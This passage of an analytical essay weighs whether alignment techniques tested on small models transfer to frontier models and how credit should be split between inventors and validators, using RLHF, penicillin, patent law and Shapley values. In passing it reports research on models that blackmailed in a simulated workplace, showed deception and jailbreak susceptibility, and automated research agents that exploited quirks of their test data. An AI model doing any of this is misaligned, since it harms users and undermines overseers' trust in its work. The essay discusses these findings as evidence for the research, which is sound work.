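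Experiments with people revealed another difficulty with debate. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described debates in which the dishonest side builds an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the faulty step, even if everyone suspects there is one. Irving and two colleagues proposed a theoretical remedy in 2025. As far as published recipes show, developers still don't routinely use debate to train their models in 2026. The technique is eight years old and has a small-scale demonstration and several encouraging tests, but nobody has clearly validated it on questions where the judge needs the help.

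### What happens in pretraining

These cases are too few to show how often small experiments mislead. The best measurements of this come from pretraining, where researchers can express a training method's quality as a single number.

That number is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method reaches a certain level of performance with an amount of computing power C, and a new method reaches the same level with less. The gain, f(C), is the factor saved:

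computing power the new method needs = C / f(C)

If f(C) is 8, the new method needs an eighth as much compute. Researchers have often treated this gain as fixed for each method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how it changes with C.

They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They put the unavoidable part of the loss at 1.9, since nobody can predict text perfectly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to bring the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the avoidable loss by about 19% for the Transformer but only 14% for the LSTM, so the gap widened as the models improved.

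A small test of the Transformer would have shown that it worked, since it was already well ahead at that scale. But anyone who assumed the same 7.9-fold gain for larger models would have badly underestimated it. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a gain of about 352-fold, even for Transformers trained with an early, inefficient recipe.

That recipe is an example of a small experiment that misled people. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI studied how to divide a growing budget between a larger model and more training text, and recommended spending most of it on the model. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models OpenAI used. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the 2020 advice would have wasted little at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but would have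 multiplied the cost of a given result by about 3.7 at 2023 budgets. This assumes developers followed the advice, which is unclear for many models.

For most innovations, a small test gives roughly the right answer. When the group removed four standard improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, the older version improved with scale at nearly the same rate as the modern one. Most single changes were worth less than a factor of two. In the group's reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the move to the Transformer and the correction of the 2020 advice account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Small experiments were therefore a reliable guide to the many minor changes but not to how much the two biggest were worth.

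The evidence for this also comes from very small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics cards. The headline figures are extrapolations. Even by the more careful of the group's two checks, if the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers were a quarter larger or smaller, the estimated total gain of 3,360 times could be anything from 485 to 35,860. But the experiments also show how useful small models can be, because the group detected a dependence on scale by testing several sizes and looking at the trend, without training a large model.

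Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Someone relying on a small test would wrongly reject such methods. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They tested two ways of simplifying the Transformer's attention mechanism, which decides how much each earlier word matters to the next one. Both harmed the smaller model, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, where anything below 1 is a loss. In the larger model, the gains were 0.93 and 0.96, close to neutral.

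The evidence covers only two model sizes and two methods, and the results are inconsistent. By the paper's definition, a method that ends with a lower loss than the standard model must have a gain of at least 1. Both methods ended with a lower loss in the larger model, which conflicts with their reported gains, so either the losses or the gains must be wrong. If the gains are wrong, the case for scale dependence is stronger, because the simplifications would have gone from harmful in the smaller model to helpful in the larger one. Small tests can also overstate a method's benefit. Sanderson and colleagues tested changes that they expected to help equally at any size, but these helped less in the larger model. Three of them together gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one.

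The pace of progress also looks different depending on scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite the work of Gundlach's group as showing that pretraining methods became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. (The study's current version puts the second figure nearer 2.1.)

One reply, from 2026, is that algorithms may favour large scale because researchers were scaling. Companies spent more on each new model, so their researchers looked for changes that would pay off at the next size up and had little reason to pursue ones that helped only small models. With flat budgets, the same people might have found a different set of improvements. This is a reasonable objection to treating scale dependence as a law of nature. It is less help to someone with a particular technique to judge, since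 a technique that needs a large model needs one regardless of why people went looking for it. (How much computing power it took to develop these innovations, which Peter Barnett has catalogued, is a separate question.)

### From pretraining to alignment

Nobody has measured anything like this for alignment techniques, and there are good reasons to doubt that the pretraining results carry over. Gundlach and colleagues mention Constitutional AI once, as an example of a method that changes what a model is useful for without making pretraining more efficient, so their measure doesn't apply to it.

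A small model may not show the behaviour an alignment technique is meant to change, whereas every language model has a loss to reduce. For example, a technique for preventing reward hacking can't be tested on a model too weak to find the loophole. A technique may also rely on an ability that small models lack, such as acting on a written comment. In both cases the small test is uninformative, because improving the technique would not change the result.

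A single multiplier also can't describe how an alignment technique scales when its effects change with model size in different ways. The benefit can hold steady while a side effect grows, as happened in one experiment where DPO damaged answers in other languages. The same side effect can even change in opposite directions at different laboratories. RLHF's harm to other abilities mostly rose with model size at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic.

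Alignment training usually starts from a pretrained model and takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it at many model sizes more easily than they can repeat pretraining, but they often haven't done so.

### Two tests of transfer

Two projects from 2026 tested directly whether methods developed on small models would work on larger ones. In both, the researchers were AI agents, which could try far more methods than people could.

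Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This setup stands in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves. It is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have by learning from correct answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong model had 4 billion.

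Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and reached 0.23. After another five days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which the agents had not worked on. The second-best method did well on mathematics but worsened the results on programming.

Anthropic then tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 in its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reports a difference of 0.5 points. The method had scored close to perfect in the small experiment, so that earlier result looks like a false positive.

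But the larger test also used a different training system and a different family of models. Anthropic says it tried only one idea and used simple scoring, and it thinks the failure may reflect the limits of this early trial. It also warns that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. If that tendency explains the failure, the small experiment failed because it was narrow, and a search confined to one pair of large models might have gone wrong in the same way.

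In August the results were better. Anthropic presents the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, as building on the first. This time, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known alignment failures, one at a time, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). Each attempt had about half an hour of training on one graphics card. The agents tried to improve results on several tests at once, while the researchers kept back another that the agents never saw.

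For each failure, the researchers applied a leading method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original. For deception, the model was 4.5 times as large. The methods still improved results on the hidden test in all ten cases. They also mostly reduced bad behaviour in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor, at both sizes.

This is the best evidence so far that small alignment experiments can be trusted, at least over small increases in scale. A factor of 4.7 is modest. In the middle of the NYU group's range of GPT-3 models, a roughly fivefold increase in size raised the result only from 1% to 9%. The larger rise came with the next 26-fold increase. Llama 3's largest version is about fifty times the size of its smallest.

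Chen and colleagues also used a model for a given failure only if its starting score on every test was above 5%, because a score near zero might mean that the model lacked some ability. This was a sensible way to get clean measurements, but it excluded the cases where a small model is most likely to give a false negative. Side effects also need watching, because the ability to follow precise instructions fell with all ten methods, by around ten points for half of them. The drops were within the margin of error for each model, but all ten methods are unlikely to have shown a drop by chance.

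The difference between April and August may have more to do with the breadth of the tests than with the models. In August the agents had to improve on three to five different tests together, whereas in April they had a single score on a single kind of task. A check in August showed that working on only one test did not produce a result that generalised. Both projects used a frontier model to do the research, though only by querying it, and studied models that anyone could download.

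Another experiment in the August study skipped the small-model stage. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data that would fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on the auditor's measure, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This doesn't test transfer, because the search took place on the large model. But it does show that a company that owns the model and can run 50 attempts at full size has less need to guess from a small one.

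### What a large test adds

A small experiment works as a screen, and how much a large test adds depends on how accurately the small one screens. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers propose 100 techniques, 10 of which would work at scale, and a small test passes 80% of those 10 and 30% of the other 90.

| | Pass the small test | Fail the small test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work at scale | 8 | 2 | 10 |
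| Would not work at scale | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Of the 35 ideas that pass the test, only 8 work, or about 23%. The test is fairly good, but most of the passes are false positives because there were far more bad ideas than good ones. If every team with a pass publishes a paper, a reader will find 35 promising demonstrations and won't be able to tell which 8 to believe.

Running the large test on those 35 techniques shows whether each one works. We can measure how much this adds in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Before any testing, the 100 proposals carry about 47 bits of uncertainty. The small test removes about 7, and testing the 35 survivors at scale removes another 27. The last 13 bits are uncertainty about the 65 techniques that nobody looks at again. In this example, most of what people learn about which techniques work comes from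 the large tests. The small test saves money, since it lets people find 8 of the 10 good techniques with 35 large runs instead of 100.

How much a small experiment shows depends heavily on how well it separates good techniques from bad ones. If 10 of 100 techniques work, and the small test passes 95% of the good ones and only 5% of the bad ones, 14 will pass on average. About two thirds of those would work, which leaves much less for a large test to settle. Testing at several sizes, giving partial credit and using a wider range of tasks all make a small test more accurate, and none of them needs a frontier model. But a small test is uninformative for techniques that rely on an ability no small model has, because the good ones may pass no more often than the bad ones. If 30 of the 100 passed in that case, about 3 of them would work, which is the same 10% as before the test.

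Nobody knows the real pass rates, because researchers rarely publish small tests that failed and hardly anyone reruns them on a larger model. This makes false negatives much harder to count than false positives. The 2017 prototype would have been among the 65. It got another chance because Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, was convinced that language was the most important place to study the problem. In 2018 he started a larger team to try again.

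## What rules are there for dividing credit between inventor and validator?

Even where large tests supply most of the evidence about a technique, whether the people who run them deserve most of the credit depends on the rule of credit. Five rules cover most of the positions people take:

- **First statement.** All the credit goes to whoever first published the idea in enough detail for a competent reader to try it.
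- **First working demonstration.** All the credit goes to whoever first made the technique work in an experiment, at any scale, and reported it.
- **Validation at scale.** All the credit goes to whoever first showed that the technique works at or near the frontier of the day, on tasks people care about.
- **Counterfactual difference.** Each contributor gets the value of what happened, minus the value of what would have happened if that contributor alone had not acted.
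- **Joint division.** All the contributors share the total value by a fixed formula, usually the Shapley value.

Anyone with a list of dated publications can try to apply the rules about statement, demonstration and validation. The rules about counterfactual difference and joint division also require judging what would have happened otherwise.

Historians, philosophers and lawyers have long argued over such rules, mostly in cases much older than AI. Penicillin is an especially useful case because different people took the main steps more than ten years apart.

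### Penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday and found mould on one of his culture plates. The bacteria around it had died. He grew the mould in broth, and the broth stopped staphylococci from growing even when diluted 500 to 800 times. Liljestrand (1945), presenting that year's Nobel Prize in medicine in *Award ceremony speech*, said that Fleming also found the broth did mice little harm and tried it on infected wounds, with moderate success in some cases. Fleming published his findings in 1929. But he was not a chemist, and his assistants could not isolate the active substance. Three biochemists tried a few years later and also failed.

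In 1938 Ernst Chain, a chemist at Oxford, read Fleming's paper and suggested to Howard Florey, the head of his department, that they study penicillin. According to *Norman Heatley* (Brack, 2015), their laboratory had already been growing the mould for years to keep dishes free of contamination. Extracting the penicillin was harder, because heat, strong acid and alkali all destroy it. Norman Heatley, a biochemist in the group, mixed the cooled broth with ether, which took up the penicillin and left some of the impurities behind. He then mixed the ether with slightly alkaline water, which drew the penicillin back out. Freeze-drying gave a brown powder that later turned out to be about 1% penicillin.

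In March 1940 two healthy mice survived an injection of the new penicillin extract. The Science History Institute's *Howard Walter Florey* describes the dose as far higher than in Fleming's similar experiment. On 25 May Florey's group ran a test that Fleming never had, infecting eight mice with streptococcus and treating four of them. The untreated mice were dead by 3:45 the next morning, and the treated ones were still alive later that morning.

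The group published its first results in patients in August 1941. They looked promising, but some treatments stopped early because the drug ran out. Florey and Heatley had gone to the United States that June to find help with production. Researchers there found a more productive mould on a rotten cantaloupe and worked out how to make the drug in bulk.

The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series from the University of Houston, splits the question of who was first with penicillin into who first knew it existed, who first saw its healing powers, and who first isolated, produced and synthesised it. The word "demonstration" is ambiguous here too, because Fleming demonstrated that the mould kills bacteria in a dish, but only the Oxford group demonstrated that it cures an infection.

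### Credit for the idea

A good reason to credit whoever publishes an idea first is that others can use the idea only once it is public. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition for originality is the main reward science offers. If that reward goes to the first to publish, researchers have a reason to share their results promptly.

United States patent law also bases inventorship on the idea. The examiners' manual, in Wiki Law School's copy of *MPEP 2137*, quotes a ruling that the question is who conceived the invention, and that carrying it out, which lawyers call reduction to practice, is irrelevant unless the two happen together. A 1994 appeal ruling, quoted in *2138 35 U.S.C. 102(g)*, calls conception "the touchstone of inventorship".

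That 1994 case was a dispute between an inventor and a validator. Scientists at the drug company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using AZT against HIV, and government scientists then ran the tests showing that it worked against the virus in human cells. The court held that an inventor did not need to know that the invention would work, and that for most of the patents the company's idea was complete before the test results came in.

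The law requires the idea to be definite and complete. Without such a requirement, the first-statement rule has no obvious limit. In 1877 Louis Pasteur and a colleague saw that bacteria from the air could destroy a culture of anthrax, and Pasteur thought this might one day help to treat disease. Liljestrand said the 1945 Nobel winners had realised Pasteur's idea. If a well-founded hope counts as a statement, Pasteur, not Fleming, gets the credit for antibiotics.

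In practice, people often don't credit whoever stated an idea first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, half seriously, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer, and he credited Merton with discovering this law. For example, Zermelo worked out the formula now named after Bradley and Terry before they did.

### Credit for making it work

Patent law has a different rule for when two people claim the same invention. USPTO's *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), which covers older applications, treats an invention as made only once someone has both conceived it and reduced it to practice. Publishing an article does not prove that anyone has made the invention. The demonstration rule has a similar rationale, since many people have ideas and most of those ideas fail.

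US patent law used to make allowance for an inventor who had an idea first but was slower to get it working. Suppose Ann has an idea in January and Bob has it independently in March. Bob gets it working in June and Ann in September. Bob would normally win, but Ann would win if she had worked on it with reasonable diligence from just before March until September. An inventor who finished first and then hid the result could lose to a rival who finished later. The United States now goes by who files first, which is much easier to establish.

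Applied to penicillin by analogy, the old test splits the credit. Fleming both conceived and demonstrated a broth that kills bacteria in a dish. For a drug that cures infections he had at most the conception, and he did not keep working towards it, so the Oxford group would have had the better claim. (A real American examiner would have reached this by a different route, if at all, because the law of the time largely ignored inventive work done abroad.)

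Oxygen is a harder case for the demonstration rule. Kuhn (1962) reviews the claimants in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Carl Scheele prepared the gas first but published too late to affect what happened. Joseph Priestley collected it in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less phlogiston, the substance chemists then believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier at first thought it was purer air, but by 1777 had recognised it as a distinct gas.

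Priestley's jar of oxygen was a weak demonstration because the sample was impure. Kuhn points out that if holding impure oxygen is enough, everyone who ever bottled air had discovered it. Lavoisier is not clearly the discoverer either, because he believed for the rest of his life that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity", an idea chemists later dropped. Kuhn concludes that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. This takes time, so any exact date is arbitrary, and often there is no single discoverer.

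Kuhn's argument counts against every rule that picks one winner, but he acknowledges a limit. When the concepts are ready in advance, people can recognise a thing and understand it at the same moment. Researchers in 2017 already knew what a reward and a policy were, so nobody had to rethink machine learning to see what the backflipping robot had done. Kuhn's oxygen example fits inoculation prompting better, because that technique first appeared as a control condition in an experiment about something else.

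### Credit for proving it

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (how someone thinks of a hypothesis) from the context of justification (the grounds for accepting it). A scientist may get an idea from a dream, but the dream is no evidence that the idea is true. Someone who thinks science is valuable because it gives us justified beliefs could use this distinction to argue that credit belongs to whoever supplied the justification.

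Reichenbach was describing what philosophers of science should study, not how to divide credit. His distinction also does not favour large tests over small ones, since Fleming's plates and the 2017 Atari experiments were evidence too.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a more practical reason. He distinguished invention from innovation, which puts something new into economic use, and held that an invention has no economic importance until then. He also thought the two tasks call for different abilities. But his argument supports crediting deployment at least as well as validation. In the case of penicillin, it favors the American manufacturers over Florey, who tested the drug on patients. Florey had opposed patenting penicillin, but the manufacturers profited from it. Between 1946 and 1956, the British firm Glaxo paid almost £500,000 in royalties for American production methods.

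*The birth of the antibiotic era* dates that era, for practical purposes, from the publication of the Oxford group's trial results in *The Lancet* on 16 August 1941. This follows the validation rule, which gives Fleming no credit even though his paper gave Chain the idea of studying penicillin. That seems clearly wrong. The rule also favours whoever owns the equipment, since a company that runs somebody else's published recipe, unchanged, on its largest model gets all the credit.

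The public mostly credited Fleming instead. According to the University of Oxford, which has an obvious interest in the matter, he had received most of the acclaim by the mid-1940s, and the others gradually faded from public view. Nearly the reverse happened with RLHF, since many accounts begin with InstructGPT. Fame is therefore poor evidence for either rule.

### What would have happened otherwise

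Counterfactual difference replaces the question of who came first with a subtraction:

credit of i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

Here v is the value that a given set of people would have produced. If a rival would have got the same result two years later, a contributor's credit is the value of having it two years sooner. The best reason for using this rule is that it measures what a funder needs to know before paying for something.

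Assigning credit by counterfactual impact handles simultaneous discovery badly. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either would have produced it without the other, so each gets zero credit. Merton argued in 1961 that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. If he was right, this rule gives individual scientists very little credit for much of what science has found.

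The opposite problem arises when several people are all necessary. Brack quotes Henry Harris, an Oxford professor, as saying that without Fleming there would have been no Chain or Florey, without Chain no Florey, without Florey no Heatley, and without Heatley no penicillin. By that reasoning, each of the four gets 100% of the credit, so the shares add up to 400%.

This can also lead to bad decisions. Sempere describes two donors with $1,000 each. Together they can fund one project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If each wants the largest counterfactual difference, both prefer the joint project, because 15 is more than 10. The world then gets 15 units when it could have had 20. Critics reply that donors who can coordinate should treat themselves as a single agent, and that ordinary subtraction then gives the right answer. That is fair, but it does not help donors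 who can't coordinate or show how to divide the credit afterwards.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way of sharing the total in the early 1950s. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time in random order. Each gets whatever their arrival adds, and their share is the average over all possible orders:

share of i = average of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

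The Shapley value is the only formula that has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, somebody who never adds anything gets nothing, and if two projects are combined, each person's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Because the Shapley value gives equal weight to both orders in which the two could contribute, it also stops either side from claiming the whole result by taking the other's contribution as given. A validator might do this by treating the inventor's paper as already there, and an inventor by arguing that some large laboratory was bound to try the idea.

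Suppose a validated technique is worth 1 and anything less is worth 0. If one inventor and one laboratory are both needed, they can arrive in two orders. Whoever arrives second completes the technique and adds 1, so each gets 1/2 when averaged over both orders.

Now add a second laboratory that could have done the same work. There are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the technique |
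|---|---|
| Inventor, laboratory A, laboratory B | Laboratory A |
| Inventor, laboratory B, laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| Laboratory A, inventor, laboratory B | Inventor |
| Laboratory B, inventor, laboratory A | Inventor |
| Laboratory A, laboratory B, inventor | Inventor |
| Laboratory B, laboratory A, inventor | Inventor |

With one inventor and two laboratories, the inventor completes the technique in four of the six possible orders and gets 2/3 of the credit, while each laboratory gets 1/6. With two independent inventors and one laboratory, the laboratory gets 2/3 and each inventor gets 1/6.

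Removing one contributor at a time gives quite different numbers:

| Who could have done it | Shapley shares | Loss from removing one | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inventor, one laboratory | 1/2 each | 1 each | 2 |
| One inventor, two laboratories | Inventor 2/3, laboratories 1/6 each | Inventor 1, laboratories 0 each | 1 |
| Two inventors, one laboratory | Laboratory 2/3, inventors 1/6 each | Laboratory 1, inventors 0 each | 1 |
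| Two inventors, two laboratories | 1/4 each | 0 each | 0 |

In general, an inventor facing n interchangeable laboratories gets n/(n + 1), because the inventor misses out only by arriving first. (Sempere guesses (n − 1)/n for a similar case about hiring. That is right only if n counts everybody involved, and it conflicts with his own figures for two and three applicants.)

Real laboratories are rarely perfect substitutes. Suppose laboratory B would also have succeeded, but with a delay that lost 40% of the value. The inventor's share is then 0.6, laboratory A's is 0.3 and laboratory B's is 0.1. If we instead measure the loss from removing each one alone, it is 1 for the inventor, 0.4 for laboratory A and 0 for laboratory B.

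Oddly, laboratory B gets a share even though it did nothing in this story. With two equal laboratories, B gets as much as A even if A did all the work and B only could have done it. Sempere accepts this sort of result. In his hiring example, the applicants who don't get the job have the same share as the one who does. That makes sense as a measure of each party's bargaining power, but few people would call it credit. If we leave out anyone who didn't take part, we are back to 1/2 each, however easy the laboratory would have been to replace.

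The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000 for the same work.

### Three ways to split a prize

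The choice of contributors also affected the 1945 Nobel Prize. The Karolinska Institute, which awards it, considered giving half to Fleming and a quarter each to Florey and Chain. That is the Shapley division if Fleming and Oxford were both necessary, Oxford counts as one contributor, and Florey and Chain split its half equally. The institute settled on a third each, which is the Shapley division if the three men count separately and all were necessary. If we add Heatley, as Harris would, everyone gets a quarter. Heatley got no share of the prize, and his first major honour, an Oxford doctorate, came in 1990.

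Liljestrand's *Nomination for Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (1945) credited Fleming with the discovery and Chain and Florey with the curative effect. The official citation in *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1945* mentions both achievements but does not assign them to anyone. However, according to a newspaper report from that week, the Dominion's *Nobel Prize Awards* (1945), the institute recognised Fleming as the real discoverer and praised Chain and Florey for exploiting his discovery.

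Equal credit makes sense only if no contributor was much easier to replace than another. Liljestrand said that penicillin would "undoubtedly" have stayed fairly unknown if the Oxford group had not taken it up. Ten years of neglect supports him, though it may only show that few people were interested. It is harder to judge how replaceable Fleming was. Other scientists had seen *Penicillium* moulds stop bacteria from growing, one of them as early as the 1890s, but most *Penicillium* species don't make penicillin and nobody knows whether theirs did.

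### How far RLHF resembles penicillin

Penicillin and RLHF were both described in print years before anyone validated them. Heatley's method for extracting penicillin was itself an invention, and so was the pretrained reward model in RLHF. Larger tests also revealed side effects that small ones had missed. The first patients to receive penicillin developed a fever caused by an impurity, and RLHF had an alignment tax.

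The comparison is weaker when it comes to people, because Fleming had no part in the Oxford work, whereas Christiano and Leike helped write both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper. In their case, a rule that moves credit from inventor to validator will partly move it from one of their papers to another.

The delays also had different causes. Nobody had to wait for a new technology to purify penicillin. Fleming's assistants had already found that it dissolves in ether, the property Heatley later relied on, but Fleming's paper reported the opposite. A good chemist might have purified it ten years sooner. RLHF, by contrast, first needed better language models, so the people who built GPT-3 were also necessary. Under the Shapley value, they get a third of the credit if they count separately from the InstructGPT team. If the two teams count as one laboratory, it gets half.

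The publication dates, 2017 and 2022, fit every row of the table of shares. The inventors' share is larger if another laboratory would soon have tried the method on a large language model, and smaller if another group would soon have published the method. To find out which applies, we would need to know who else was working on the problem, how far they had got and what was holding them back.

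## How does the verdict on frontier access change with the rule?

The rules based on first statement, first demonstration and validation at scale each pick out one step in a technique's history, and the record usually shows which model the researchers used for that step. The table applies these rules to six techniques. For first demonstration, it counts only language models, because RLHF's first demonstration could otherwise be a program playing Tetris. "Yes" means the researchers applied the technique to a frontier model of the day. A question mark means a reasonable person could fill in the cell differently.

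| Technique | First statement | First demonstration on a language model | Validation at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | No? | Yes |
| Direct preference optimization | No | No? | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | No | No | Yes? |
| Inoculation prompting | Unclear | Unclear | Yes? |
| Constitutional AI | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? |
| Debate | No | Yes? | None yet |

RLHF's first statement gets a no whether we date it to 2011 or 2017. Its first demonstration is doubtful because some people would call the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI used close enough to the frontier of 2019. The same cell for direct preference optimization (DPO) becomes a yes if querying counts, since GPT-4 did most of the judging. (The same goes for any early work that used a large model to label or grade its results.)

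Inoculation prompting has no single answer because two groups proposed it, one using GPT-4.1 and the other using small open models. One Anthropic paper fills all three cells for Constitutional AI. Its main model was large for 2022 but less than a third the size of GPT-3, and writing down the idea required no model. The first encouraging results for debate came from strong models, but a small debater also helped its judge in the same year.

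The other two question marks are about whether the technique succeeded. Sparse autoencoders have not clearly proved useful on large models, and inoculation has had mixed results outside Anthropic.

A critic of the companies would choose the first-statement rule, which gives four clear noes, while a company would choose validation at scale, which gives five yeses and no noes. But validation at scale means a test on a model at or near the frontier, so that rule could never give a no. Anyone who credits the validators has settled the answer by choosing the rule, and the five yeses are not evidence for that answer.

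The column is more informative about the kind of access. In all five cases, the test consisted of fine-tuning an already pretrained model or inspecting its activations, so it did not require pretraining a new one.

The rules about counterfactual difference and joint division assign shares of the credit instead of giving a yes or a no. If five companies could have run Meta's test of DPO equally well, the Shapley value gives the inventors at Stanford five sixths of the credit, and the companies split the rest. Anthropic both invented and validated Constitutional AI, so it gets all the credit however we divide it. That doesn't show whether its researchers or its large model mattered more.

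These six cases illustrate how the rules can lead to different verdicts. They can't be used to estimate how often safety research needs a frontier model, because they were chosen for being well known and well documented, and techniques mostly become well known after somebody makes them work on a large model. A technique that works on small models but has never been used on larger ones was unlikely to be included in the table.

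### Counting across the field

A 2026 survey, published as a blog post, tried to measure this directly. Its author collected 521 AI safety papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an overview of the field. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then graded how far each one's central result depended on frontier models, based on the text, the publication date, the models used and information about the most capable model of the time. It marked 44 as having too little evidence to grade, which left 477.

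| Score | What the central result depended on | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No experiments on AI models, such as a proof | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models materially improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | Abilities, behaviour or access that only the frontier offers | 13 | 2.7% |

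The grader could give a 4 only if the work used a frontier model and there was evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. One of the author's examples of a 3 is a 2025 experiment in which models resorted to blackmail in a simulated workplace. The researchers tested the leading models, but DeepSeek-R1 also blackmailed in 79% of the main trials, so the effect did not depend on using a leading model. An example of a 4 is deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 to think through a written safety policy before answering.

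Both examples could have received the opposite verdict. DeepSeek-R1 was a strong model in 2025, and a broader definition of the frontier might include it. Deliberative alignment scored 4 partly because the paper did not test its central result on a weaker model, but a weaker model might have done well.

The survey defined influential papers as the top quarter by citations per year (at least 45.8). Among the 96 scored papers in that group, the share that depended on the frontier rises to 7.3% and the share that stronger models assisted rises to 47.9%. The first figure represents only seven papers, so reclassifying one would move it by a percentage point. Still, those seven are more than half of the 13 frontier-dependent papers.

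Frontier laboratories contributed to 36.3% of the papers whose affiliations the author could identify, and to 52.0% of the highly cited ones. A paper counts if even one of its organisations is a frontier laboratory, so some of the credit belongs to universities and non-profits. The laboratories' own work also depends more on strong models, though 47.3% of it still scored 1 or 2, meaning that the results did not need the best models, even though the researchers had access to them.

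### Necessity or help

The survey's answer on frontier access depends on which papers we count. If we count only the papers that needed access, the answer is the share that scored 4. If we also count the papers that access helped, it is the share that scored 3 or 4.

| Papers | Frontier necessary | Frontier necessary, or stronger models helped |
|---|---|---|
| All scored papers | 2.7% | 35.6% |
| Most cited | 7.3% | 55.2% |
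| Frontier laboratory involved | 6.1% | 52.7% |
| Other known affiliations | 1.1% | 29.3% |

Counting papers that stronger models helped, as well as those that needed them, multiplies the overall figure by 13. Looking only at the most cited papers multiplies it by less than three, so what we count matters far more than which papers we look at. From the same survey, a critic can say that 97% of safety research did not need the frontier, and a company can say that most of the influential research needed or benefited from stronger models.

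Neither count matches a rule of credit exactly. A stronger model may help by grading answers or generating training data, which is not validation. But the necessity count comes close to measuring what it took to show an effect for the first time, which biases it against validators. A team that validates a technique at scale is usually confirming something others have shown on a smaller model, which earns at most a 3 on the survey's scale. Work will therefore rarely be rated as needing a frontier model. Even InstructGPT would probably get a 3, as work merely "assisted" by GPT-3, because RLHF had already worked on smaller models.

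### Five disagreements out of ten

The author graded ten randomly chosen papers by hand, and the grades matched the language model's on five. The other five disagreements were all between a 2 and a 3, and came from differences in how a larger model's contribution was graded. If a paper showed an effect on a small model and then found that a larger judge agreed better with people, the language model tended to count that gain as material help and give a 3. Under the author's rule, a paper stays at 2 once a smaller model has established its central claim.

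This disagreement is again about credit. The language model gave weight to what the larger model added, as someone who credits validation would, while the author gave weight to where the effect first appeared. They read the same papers and could differ without disagreeing about any experiment.

The language model gave the higher score in four of the five disagreements and the lower score in one, so three fewer papers in ten would count as assisted under the author's rule. If that held for all 477 papers, the combined share for which frontier access was necessary or helpful would fall from 35.6% to about 6%. Ten papers are far too few to support that estimate, but they show that the 32.9% in the assisted category depends heavily on how the grader interpreted its instructions.

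The necessity figure looks more reliable. The author had the same 100 papers graded under three sets of instructions: the standard ones, a set that favoured the companies' view and a set that favoured the critics'. The number of papers scoring 4 was zero, five and zero respectively, and the number scoring 3 was 32, 40 and 30. Even under the instructions that favoured the companies, few papers were judged impossible without frontier access. However, none of the ten papers checked by hand involved a 4, so nobody has checked the language model's judgement on the category that matters most to the companies' argument.

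### Where dependence is common

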